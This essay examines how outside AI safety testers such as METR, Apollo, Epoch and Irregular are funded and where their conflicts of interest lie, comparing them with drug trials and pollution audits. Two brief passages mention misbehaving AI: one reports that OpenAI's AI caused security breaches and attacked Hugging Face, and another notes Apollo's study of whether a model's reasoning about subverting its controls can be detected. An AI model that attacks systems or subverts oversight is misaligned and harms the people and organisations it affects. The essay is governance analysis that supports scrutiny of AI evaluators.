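None of these comparisons shows that money changed the results, because a drug company may fund trials of drugs it already has reason to think are good. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies do this and also choose weaker drugs to compare theirs with. She avoided both problems by studying antidepressants and antipsychotics, where different funders had often tested the same drugs against each other. For instance, Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of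 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's manufacturer, and in one of three trials with other funding.

Over the whole sample, a drug looked 49 percent more effective in trials its manufacturer funded than in trials that compared it with the same rival drugs but that its manufacturer did not fund. ScienceBlog reports that the initial analysis covered 509 published trials. This comparison is the closest the medical evidence comes to an experiment on the effect of who pays.

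Most of the effect came from what sponsors did after a trial finished. Trials in which a sponsor's drug did badly were less likely to be published, and much of the effect disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. She found no sign that sponsors chose favourable doses or patients, though they may have made choices that the data did not record. Ridker and Torres saw only "minimal" evidence of publication bias in cardiology, because about 41 percent of the trials in the journals they studied found no difference or favoured the older treatment. That figure doesn't show how many disappointing trials went unpublished.

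From 2005, the leading medical journals refused to publish a trial unless its investigators had registered it in advance. The sponsorship effect was smaller after that, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. An equivalent for AI would be a public register that listed each outside test before it began, so readers of a system card could see which tests went unreported.

In medicine, sponsors have unusual control over the research question. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that they can influence a study in many ways, from the framing of questions to "spin" in the conclusions. Sponsors often control the data as well. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet* and found only one in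 which academic authors had entered the data without help from the sponsor or a research contractor. AI developers have less control over the question than medical sponsors do when a tester such as METR or Apollo designs its own evaluation, but about as much when they hire a firm to fill in part of an internal test plan.

The direction of the bias is also harder to predict for AI developers than for drug companies. A drug company wants its drug to look effective. An AI developer wants its safeguards to look strong, but it may not mind a report that its model is alarmingly good at hacking, because that also advertises the model.

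The medical comparison also does not quite match the one between contractors and safety nonprofits, because the for-profit funders in these trials mostly made the product being tested and so correspond to AI developers. A nonprofit that takes a fee from OpenAI therefore belongs in the same group as a contractor that does, while METR, which takes no fee, belongs in the other group.

### Paying testers from a common fund

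Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay assessors on developers' behalf, which could make assessors less eager to please the developers they test. Each large developer might contribute 0.05 percent of what it invests in general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels that was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to what a large listed company pays its financial auditors. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, and philanthropists could add to it. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set eligibility rules and approve methods. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference and would have to stop assessing a company after a set period.

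Kalkar and colleagues' proposal for a common fund is similar. Both proposals resemble the first two parts of the Gujarat package, assignment and pooled pay, more than the last two. Neither depends on a second team repeating a sample of the work, although the Gujarat study gives no reason to think the first two parts are enough without that check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* takes a milder approach, recommending public registers of conflicts of interest, disclosure of financial ties and a cooling-off period for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. These measures are easy to adopt and worth having, but such rules do little when nobody checks the auditors' work and clients still pick their auditors. Gujarat already had certification, a limit on how long an auditor could serve one plant and the threat of disqualification, and its auditors still misreported more than a quarter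 of readings.

The most serious objection to assigning testers is that they may lack the right expertise. Any certified firm in Gujarat could sample a chimney, but a lottery among AI testers might send a specialist in biological weapons to assess a model's hacking ability. The fund could draw only from testers in the right speciality, but some specialities have too few testers for a random draw to make much difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that many frontier AI experts hold equity in the companies, and excluding them would shrink the pool further.

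Expertise also includes knowing the client. A tester inside a developer may need weeks to learn how its systems work. Duflo and colleagues anticipate this problem for complicated audits, such as financial ones, and suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. Longer assignments give the two sides more time to become friendly, which rotation is supposed to prevent. They still seem better for AI testing, provided that the developer cannot end them early or choose the next tester, because the plants' power to replace their auditors is what made relationships in Gujarat corrupting.

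Gujarat's pool paid nearly twice the usual price for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly by reducing pollution. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, but the cost would be small compared with what developers spend on computers. The shortage of skilled people is a bigger constraint than money, because repeating a fifth of all evaluations would take engineers away from new ones. It would also create a security risk by giving a second outside team access to secret models.

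Developers would still control access under a fund. A developer could accept its assigned tester and then give it an old checkpoint, too little time or no internal records. Kalkar and colleagues would let a tester report insufficient evidence as a finding in its own right, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. This would help a fund's testers a good deal, but only if someone treats the finding as a failure.

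The fund would also become the most important client of every tester that relied on it. Testers would have to keep its administrators happy, and the administrators would have to keep contributions coming in. If contributions were voluntary, a developer that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying, and the developers together could close the fund. Plants in Gujarat could not opt out, because a court had ordered the audits and the regulator could shut down a plant that did not file one. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. An AI fund without a law behind it would be new, and it would depend on the goodwill of the companies it was meant to check.

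## What each kind of tester lives on

No common fund exists yet, so testers get their money from developers, investors, donors, governments and customers for their other products. The mix of sources determines how much a tester would lose if a developer stopped dealing with it. American charities must file public accounts, and many also list their donors. Private companies announce the money they raise but seldom say what they earn or who pays them, so most of the gaps in the funding information concern commercial testers.

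### Security firms with venture capital

When Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million, it described its annual revenue only as "millions." According to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, the venture firm Sequoia first invested $30 million, and a second round of about $50 million followed within weeks. Irregular then had 25 employees. Its founders told the newspaper that revenue came from the largest labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UK government was also a client. The Information, a technology news site, also names Google DeepMind as a client.

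Investors' money gives a tester some independence from its clients. If each employee cost $400,000 a year, the $80 million Irregular raised would pay for 25 people for eight years without any contracts. But investors expect growth, and Irregular's main market has only a few buyers. To justify the investment, it will have to sell much more to the same developers or find other customers who are impressed that those developers use it, and both plans depend on staying on good terms with the developers.

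Gray Swan, which runs contests to break AI models, has sought other customers. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced a $40 million funding round led by the venture firms Wing and Madrona, and reported more than 20 customers, including both developers and ordinary businesses. More than 15,000 people have attacked models in Gray Swan's contests, and the company uses the million or so attacks they produced to train two products. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI system to find weaknesses, and Cygnal blocks dangerous behaviour while the system is running. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* describes the company's product and its work for developers as "the same work".

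Besides paying fees, developers supply Gray Swan with unreleased models for its contests, which improve its products, and mention it in their system cards. Link advertises that 11 recent system cards cite the company, and a partner at Wing presents the developers' trust as a reason for other businesses to buy from it. If a developer dropped Gray Swan, losing the publicity might hurt the company more than losing the fee.

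Some of Gray Swan's incentives favour candour. A business will pay for protection only if it believes that models are unsafe without it, so Gray Swan benefits from showing that they can be broken. Contestants who win prizes for successful attacks also have no reason to spare the developer. The findings could be softened only later, when Gray Swan and the contest's sponsor decide what to report. The sponsor need not be a developer; Gray Swan's *Latest News* includes the results of a 2025 contest run with the UK's AI Security Institute.

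Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, a connection that would not appear in a list of Gray Swan's income.

### Consultancies that also use the model

The largest sum in this field so far comes from a partnership between Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team inside Anthropic to red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work.

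Accenture's investment of $200 million a year is roughly 0.3 percent of its annual revenue of about $70 billion, and it could lose all its AI testing work without much harm. Its other dealings with Anthropic matter more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI.

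This gives Accenture a reason to soften a report even if Anthropic would never punish it for a harsh one. If Accenture found that Claude was unsafe, it would have to explain the finding to its own staff and to clients it had helped to adopt Claude. But it would have much more to explain if it passed a model that later harmed those clients, so its reputation also gives it a strong reason to report problems. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on business ties would rule out the arrangement anyway.

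Deloitte has a similar tie. It helped build Anthropic's tests for biological risk, and in October 2025 it announced it would make Claude available to about 470,000 of its staff.

A new law may help explain why a consultancy would invest so much in a small market. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) gives the terms of the Illinois audit law, which the governor signed in July. The law will cover frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require them to publish summaries of their audits. Large professional firms already know how to make money from compulsory audits. The law will guarantee fees to auditors as a group but not to any particular firm, so firms will have more repeat business to compete for.

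### Why data-labelling firms are a special case

A data-labelling firm may test a model for a developer that spends far more on the firm's training data than on its testing. The Information describes a project in which a company paid at least 300 experts $100 an hour to answer PhD-level questions, each of which took about two hours. OpenAI used the answers to improve its models. If 300 experts answered 50 questions each, their pay alone would come to about $3 million.

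Suppose a labelling firm sells a developer $100 million of training data and $1 million of testing. If a critical report lowered the chance of renewing the data contract by two percentage points, it would cost the firm an expected $2 million, twice the testing fee. The testing would be badly exposed to pressure even though it brought in only about 1 percent of the firm's income from that developer.

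The firm may also be testing its own work. If a model gives bad medical advice because the firm's experts wrote bad medical answers, the firm would have to criticise its main product to report the problem candidly. On the other hand, a labelling firm has a reason to report weaknesses that new training data could fix, because doing so helps it sell more data.

Scale AI shows how quickly this kind of income can disappear. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Reuters soon reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but now planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale. In July Scale laid off about 14 percent of its staff.

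Scale's customers were worried about confidentiality, not its candour. Training data can reveal what a developer wants its next model to do, and they did not want Meta to find out. But the episode supports the earlier point that having several clients is poor protection if they all react to the same event. It also left Scale more dependent on Meta, so outsiders have good reason to discount anything favourable Scale publishes about Meta's models.

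### The chance of being bought

A developer that buys a testing company pays far more than a testing fee. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke several times in summer 2026 with Goodfire, the interpretability company. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Mowshowitz doesn't say whether "valuable" means useful to the world or expensive to buy. By mid-November Goodfire was one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators.

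Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, in a round that the venture firm Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined. It raised another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Months later, OpenAI was considering buying Goodfire for at least four times that valuation. If Anthropic still held its stake, it would have made money from a sale to OpenAI, its main rival.

The prospect of being bought can easily outweigh everything else in the incentive model. Suppose a tester's owners see a 2 percent chance that a developer will buy the company for $5 billion, and expect a harsh public report to halve that chance. Publishing the report would cost them an expected $50 million. A rule that fees must not depend on results would not affect this incentive, because no fee is involved.

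Earlier in 2026, OpenAI also bought Promptfoo, whose tools let businesses red-team their own AI applications. In October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*, it was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Each such purchase removes a possible outside tester and forces rival developers to decide whether to keep using a tool that a competitor owns, as Scale's customers had to.

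Founders may not behave as the arithmetic suggests. A developer trying to understand its own failures may value a company that finds them well, and will see much of that work in private. The prospect of a sale also attracts investors, who pay for research that donors might not. But a tester discussing a sale to a developer should disclose the talks in any report on that developer's models, and companies usually keep such talks secret.

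### METR: no money, many tokens

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says its first large-scale funding came from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, which provided about $17 million in 2024. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models.

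METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier appeal, it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Including donations made at their direction prevents employees from giving through donor-advised funds, accounts from which a sponsoring charity pays out grants on the donor's advice. Many wealthy people give this way. The rule probably costs METR a lot of money, because few groups are both as rich and as worried about AI as the staff of these companies. As worded, it does not cover former employees.

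METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers normally charge for them. METR uses the free ones for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and doesn't state their dollar value. A grant to another nonprofit gives some idea of what they may be worth. In July 2026, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and tests models, received $600,000 from a donor for its computing budget alone.

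Free tokens are less corrupting than cash in one respect, because METR can't use them to pay salaries or build up savings. But they come with the access METR would find hardest to replace.

### Nonprofits that charge developers

Other nonprofits do take developers' money, in different amounts and under different rules.

Epoch AI's *Funders* is unusually detailed. It gives the amount and date of most donations of $70,000 or more, and lists paid work for outside organisations, though it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. The foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Epoch about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, including $22.7 million in the final month. That is roughly 96 percent of the money from donations listed with an amount. By this measure, Epoch depends more on one donor than many contractors do on one client.

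Epoch has also worked for four of the companies whose models it studies. This work includes evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and several projects for OpenAI. Epoch says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, so that its donors don't subsidise its clients.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch published in November 2024. Epoch did not disclose the funding until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing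 the partnership earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open about it.

None of this shows that the score was false, and Epoch kept some problems back from OpenAI so that it could check such results itself. But readers judged the score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and had seen most of the answers. Nonprofit status did not prevent this, since a charity had signed the contract that kept readers from knowing. Epoch now promises to disclose any industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. It still works for OpenAI, and its projects in 2026 include an audit of the FrontierMath data.

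Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that the gains would give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. If the portfolio includes Alphabet, Google's parent, Epoch owns part of a company whose models it evaluates. Anthropic would disqualify an evaluator that held Anthropic equity, and the same principle would count against Epoch in that case.

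FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also tests unreleased models, has a policy of charging for-profit developers market rates where practical but limiting their combined payments to 10 percent of its annual revenue (*We are committed to transparency*). It also promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from this work.

The incentive model gives a rough idea of what such a cap achieves. In the earlier example, a tester that got 40 percent of its income from one developer was better off being candid only if the chance of exposure was above 20 percent. With a 10 percent share, the threshold falls to about 3 percent. Because FAR.AI's cap applies to all developers combined, it also protects against all of them reacting badly to the same report. The cap does not limit free access or computing credits, so METR could easily meet the same cap and still depend on developers.

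Transluce is funded by both donations and earned revenue, and it hopes to earn more. In an appeal on the donation site Manifund, it set a target of $11 million for the year and said earned revenue made up about 20 percent of its funding. It wanted to build that revenue into a sustainable business and use donations for public-interest work when commercial incentives favored other work. It planned to spend only 15 percent of the new money, or $1.65 million if it reached its target, on evaluating new models and risks of urgent public concern, and most of the rest on research.

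Transluce's agent-analysis tool, Docent, has users at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, METR and Apollo. Transluce also has a contract with the European AI Office. It is taking no payment for its embedded assessment at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Even without a fee, Transluce may still hope that developers will use its tools and let its staff back in. It and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027.

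### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research used to rely largely on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a $2,178,700 grant for its general support, after earlier support in June 2023. When Apollo Research announced its conversion to a public benefit corporation in January 2026, it argued that frontier AI safety would become a large market, and that a company could grow to the size the problem required more easily than a charity could. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The announcement did not include the total raised.

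The investors' money was for building products, starting with the agent-monitoring tool. Apollo said it would first look for customers among companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, and later sell to a broader market. Philanthropy would also continue to support its governance work.

Converting a charity into a company raises the question of who owns the work its donors paid for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to keep, and the new company bought that property from the nonprofit at the firm's valuation. Apollo said it had warned foundations since 2023 that it might convert. These steps make it less likely that investors got the research too cheaply, but the market for research on scheming barely exists, so nobody can be sure what it will be worth.

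To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about the risks of advanced AI. The board had three seats at the time, so he held a third of the votes.

The case for the change is better than critics of for-profit testing might expect. Donors may not want to pay for work that rich companies can afford, and a nonprofit waiting for grants may struggle to hire engineers those companies also want. If many ordinary businesses buy the monitoring tool, Apollo will depend less on any one developer. It would be freer to publish a harsh report than a charity that relied on two or three labs for access and one foundation for money.

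But Apollo's first customers may be the companies it evaluates, so it could lose a software sale as well as future testing work if it writes a critical report. One mission director out of three, or two out of six, can be outvoted. The legal form helps only a little, because in Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its public purpose, and those shareholders may gain from the neglect.

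Selling monitoring tools could also bias Apollo towards alarming conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study, among other things, whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. A finding that it could not would be useful to the public, but it would also help Apollo sell its tools.

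The conversion happened less than a year ago, so it is too early to tell which of these pressures will matter. The change seems to have made Apollo's incentives harder to judge without clearly making them worse. Apollo could help by disclosing, in every report on a developer, whether that developer has bought its product or is negotiating to buy it.

### What developers say about paying testers

OpenAI has the clearest general policy. It says it offers every outside assessor direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, and that those that decline do so on principle. It says it offers this compensation because testing needs stable funding. That is a fair point, because if developers paid nobody, only groups with generous donors or something else to sell could afford to test their models.

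Credits are a less neutral payment than cash, because a tester can spend cash on studying any company's models but can use OpenAI's credits only on OpenAI's own. A group that refuses cash on principle may still need credits to do the work.

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had commissioned tests from independent organisations, which it defined as having no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI said yes and listed METR, Apollo and Irregular. It added that it had paid private consultants "in some instances". A few months later, Irregular's founders said that OpenAI was a source of their revenue. Taken literally, the survey's definition would exclude a paid tester, so OpenAI seems to have read it as allowing fees but not closer ties.

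Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a common pool or from government, neither of which is available yet. It lists Accenture, METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio as evaluators, but METR takes no money from it. Anthropic's rule against financial dependence would allow an ordinary fee if the tester had enough other income. Accenture easily passes on that reading, but a small nonprofit might fail after accepting a much smaller sum.

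Most of what is known about Google DeepMind's payments comes from its testers. Google DeepMind has hired Irregular. Epoch's list of collaborations includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind in 2025 and a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026. These engagements show that Google DeepMind works with both companies and nonprofits, but not whether it offers them all the same terms.

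### Sources of income compared

| Tester | Main sources of income | What it gets from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Consulting for businesses and governments | Direct funding from Anthropic for embedded evaluation |
| Irregular | $80 million of venture capital; fees of "millions" a year | Fees from OpenAI and Anthropic; work for Google DeepMind |
| Gray Swan | $40 million of venture capital in 2026; security products | Business from frontier developers; models for contests; mentions in system cards |
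| Scale AI | Training data | Data and testing contracts; Meta owns 49 percent |
| Goodfire | Venture capital, including $150 million in 2026 | Investment from Anthropic in 2025; embedded work at OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Investors, philanthropy and commercial work | Access for evaluations; possible sales of its monitoring tool |
| METR | Donations; a small European AI Office contract | Free tokens and access, but no money |
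| Transluce | Donations; about 20 percent earned revenue | Computing, devices and workspace for its OpenAI pilot, but no fee |
| Epoch AI | Donations, mostly from Coefficient Giving | Contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic |
| FAR.AI | Philanthropy | Fees, capped at 10 percent of its revenue |

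## Whether donors, staff and friendships compromise nonprofits

METR refuses developers' money, but several critics say this does not make it independent of the developers. An evaluator can have many other ties to a developer through its staff and donors. Staff may have worked for the developer, be married to someone with a role there or hope to get a job there, and donors may own part of it.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the broadest version of this charge. He mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

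Bak-Coleman says his point is about this structure and how it looks to the public, not about anyone's intentions. He only needs to show that the ties exist to make that point. It is harder to establish whether they make reports less candid, because donors, former employers, spouses and shared beliefs may push a tester in different directions.

### Donors who own part of a developer

METR's rule against gifts from employees of frontier AI companies does not mention investors. The supporters that METR lists include Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt also invested in it. The rule therefore allows an early investor in Anthropic to support METR through a foundation,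 even though Anthropic's employees can't donate. METR's list does not include its supporters' investments.

SE Gyges, who writes the newsletter *Very Sane AI*, is more concerned about Coefficient Giving, whose main funders also invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but says METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Passing a grant through a second institution probably gives the original donor less influence over METR, but makes the connection harder for readers to find.

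Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Those donors would then no longer get richer when Anthropic's value rises. But a charity that holds the shares will have more to give away, and the groups that depend on its grants will benefit too. Epoch AI would be more exposed to this than METR, because nearly all of Epoch AI's listed donations come from Coefficient Giving.

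A donor's stake in a company will soften a report only if the donor cares how the report affects the company and the tester knows or guesses this. Many of these donors fund AI safety because AI frightens them, so they may value an accurate warning far more than a small rise in the price of their shares. Of the ties the critics describe, this one seems the least likely to change what an evaluator writes. It is also one of the easiest to disclose, since a tester could ask its large donors whether they own shares in the companies it assesses.

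### Staff who change employers

People move between developers and testers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR, and Bak-Coleman names several others with ties to OpenAI.

Page Hedley runs Guidelight, a Forum member. According to Guidelight's biography of him, he was OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman presents Hedley's career as typical of a revolving door. But in 2025 Hedley helped organise an open letter asking state attorneys general to stop OpenAI from restructuring. Some people leave a company because they disagree with it, and any bias they have is against it.

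Luke Hewitt's case is less clear. Hewitt says on his website that he has consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people's opinions, and OpenAI credits him as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report for the nonprofit Transluce on how models, including GPT-4o, behave towards users with mental health problems. The two jobs covered different risks, but readers of the Transluce report would still want to know about his work for OpenAI.

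AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has worked at a developer knows what records it keeps, which internal tests its staff take seriously and where a careless company would cut corners. A tester that refused to hire such people would be easier to fool. Testers therefore have good reason to employ them, but their reports should still disclose that history.

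An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer is harder to defend against a charge of bias than one who used to work there. The former employee's pay no longer depends on what the developer thinks, unless they kept shares, but the job applicant's future pay does. Suppose an evaluator earns $250,000 a year at a nonprofit and could earn $1 million at the developer. If a harsh report lowered the chance of an offer from 50 percent to 30 percent, writing it would cost the evaluator an expected $150,000 a year. A nonprofit with no fee, contract or equity at stake could therefore still send someone with a strong financial reason to be lenient.

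### How METR judges its own conflicts

METR's conflict-of-interest policy includes a test that could cover all of these ties. The policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, has staff describe in full any potential conflicts of interest for the people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. Staff then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports.

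This test is sensible because it takes account of what each person did, so a conflict matters less if the person only maintained some software than if they wrote the conclusions. It can also catch ties that a fixed list would miss. But METR applies the test to its own staff, and people who work with an evaluator every day and know them to be honest may overestimate how much a stranger would trust them. US securities rules include a similar general test for financial auditors, based on what a reasonable investor would conclude, but add fixed prohibitions that apply however honest the auditor seems.

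METR applied the policy in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Bak-Coleman, METR disclosed that one of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR also answered "No" to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment.

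Bak-Coleman rightly treats this as evidence that the question is weak. But METR's answer was true, and his source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure. The question did not require METR to mention these embarrassing talks, so the disclosure counts in favour of its candour.

Disclosing a conflict does not remove it. The professional code for American accountants goes further by requiring an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client to tell the firm and stop working on that client's audit until the talks end. METR could adopt this rule with little disruption, since it would lose the person for only one assessment. The scarcity of experts is hardly an objection, because an expert can usually finish the assessment before applying for the job.

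Readers also can't easily correct for such a conflict, because the direction of the bias isn't obvious. A company about to sell shares might welcome a finding that AI is making its researchers much faster, but it might also worry that the finding would alarm regulators. A reader who knows about the job talks can trust the report less, but can't tell whether its estimate is more likely to be too high or too low.

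### AEF-1 and the rules in older fields

After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, and his second post is largely a list of its loopholes.

Under AEF-1, the developer must not have had "organizational or financial control over the evaluator", and the evaluator must have clearly disclosed any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. A checklist covers specific ties, including current jobs with the developer or its direct competitors.

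Disclosure rules in other fields usually cover past interests as well as current ones. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Under that rule, METR would have had to disclose Tom Cunningham's previous job at OpenAI, which he left for METR around September 2025. METR credits him with work on evaluations and infrastructure for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI and three other developers in February and March 2026. Bak-Coleman points out that the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. Neither METR nor Cunningham hid the move, since he is on METR's public staff list and wrote about it on his own website, but someone reading the report would have to know to look for it.

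The American rules for financial auditors instead let a client's former employee join the audit firm, but bar them from auditing any period in which they worked for the client. Cunningham left OpenAI several months before the period that METR assessed, so a similar rule would have allowed him to do the work. The two rules fit together well, because the auditors' rule would let METR use a former employee's expertise and the journal's rule would make sure readers knew that it had done so.

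AEF-1 is also weak on rivals, because it forbids control by the developer under assessment but not by one of its competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic without breaking this rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake that OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman compares this with the procedures of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines. They count a tie to a company that makes a competing product as relevant. Panel members with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. A testing organisation could similarly let a conflicted expert explain a developer's systems to colleagues, who would then write the conclusions without the expert's involvement.

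To show how much the checklist could miss, Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, none of the checklist's specific questions would cover any of this. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts should cover all of it, so an evaluator who kept quiet would still be breaking the standard. But people filling in a long form tend to answer only the questions on it, and it would be easy to add a few more.

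His complaint that AEF-1 can't deal with a tester's hope of future access is harder to fix. Readers could guess that testers have this hope, so disclosing it adds nothing, and only a change in who controls access would remove it.

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. Bak-Coleman notes that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and about a third are to its authors' own work. This may explain why the checklist omits recent employment, which is a standard item. The testers also wrote the standard for themselves. Transluce chairs the Forum, and METR staff contributed to the text.

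Young professions often write their own rules at first, and a public body may later take over. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have. But the office already pays METR and Transluce for technical help, so any rules it set would apply to its own contractors.

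### Marriages, friends and a shared office

METR investigated how OpenAI's systems came to attack Hugging Face. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

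The reply matters because it means the investigator was not examining a company that their spouse was then helping to govern. But organisations usually talk to a future board member for some time before appointing them. If OpenAI and Christiano were already discussing the seat during the investigation, the couple had an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. The dates of those talks would settle whether they had that interest, and METR's own test suggests publishing them, since a reasonable outsider would probably want to know.

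Gyges's evidence about friendships comes largely from METR. METR has acknowledged in a report that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's honesty but argues that METR understates the problem. People would generally consider an accountant conflicted if they had lived with or dated someone they were auditing, or if the accountant's managers had that kind of history with the client's managers. Gyges thinks those standards would probably require METR to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

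Gyges also mentions Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees once held senior positions at Coefficient Giving. These ties are more distant than a marriage between an investigator and a board member. They suggest that METR's staff know and probably respect some of the people they assess, but not that any particular evaluator would gain from a lenient report.

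Friendship could still affect a report more than money does, because people rarely think of giving a friend the benefit of the doubt as taking a bribe. An evaluator who has had lunch with Anthropic's safety researchers for years may accept an oral explanation from them but ask a stranger to document the same thing. But friends inside a company may also tell an evaluator about problems that its management would rather not discuss. A shared office makes both more likely, and outsiders cannot tell which happens more often.

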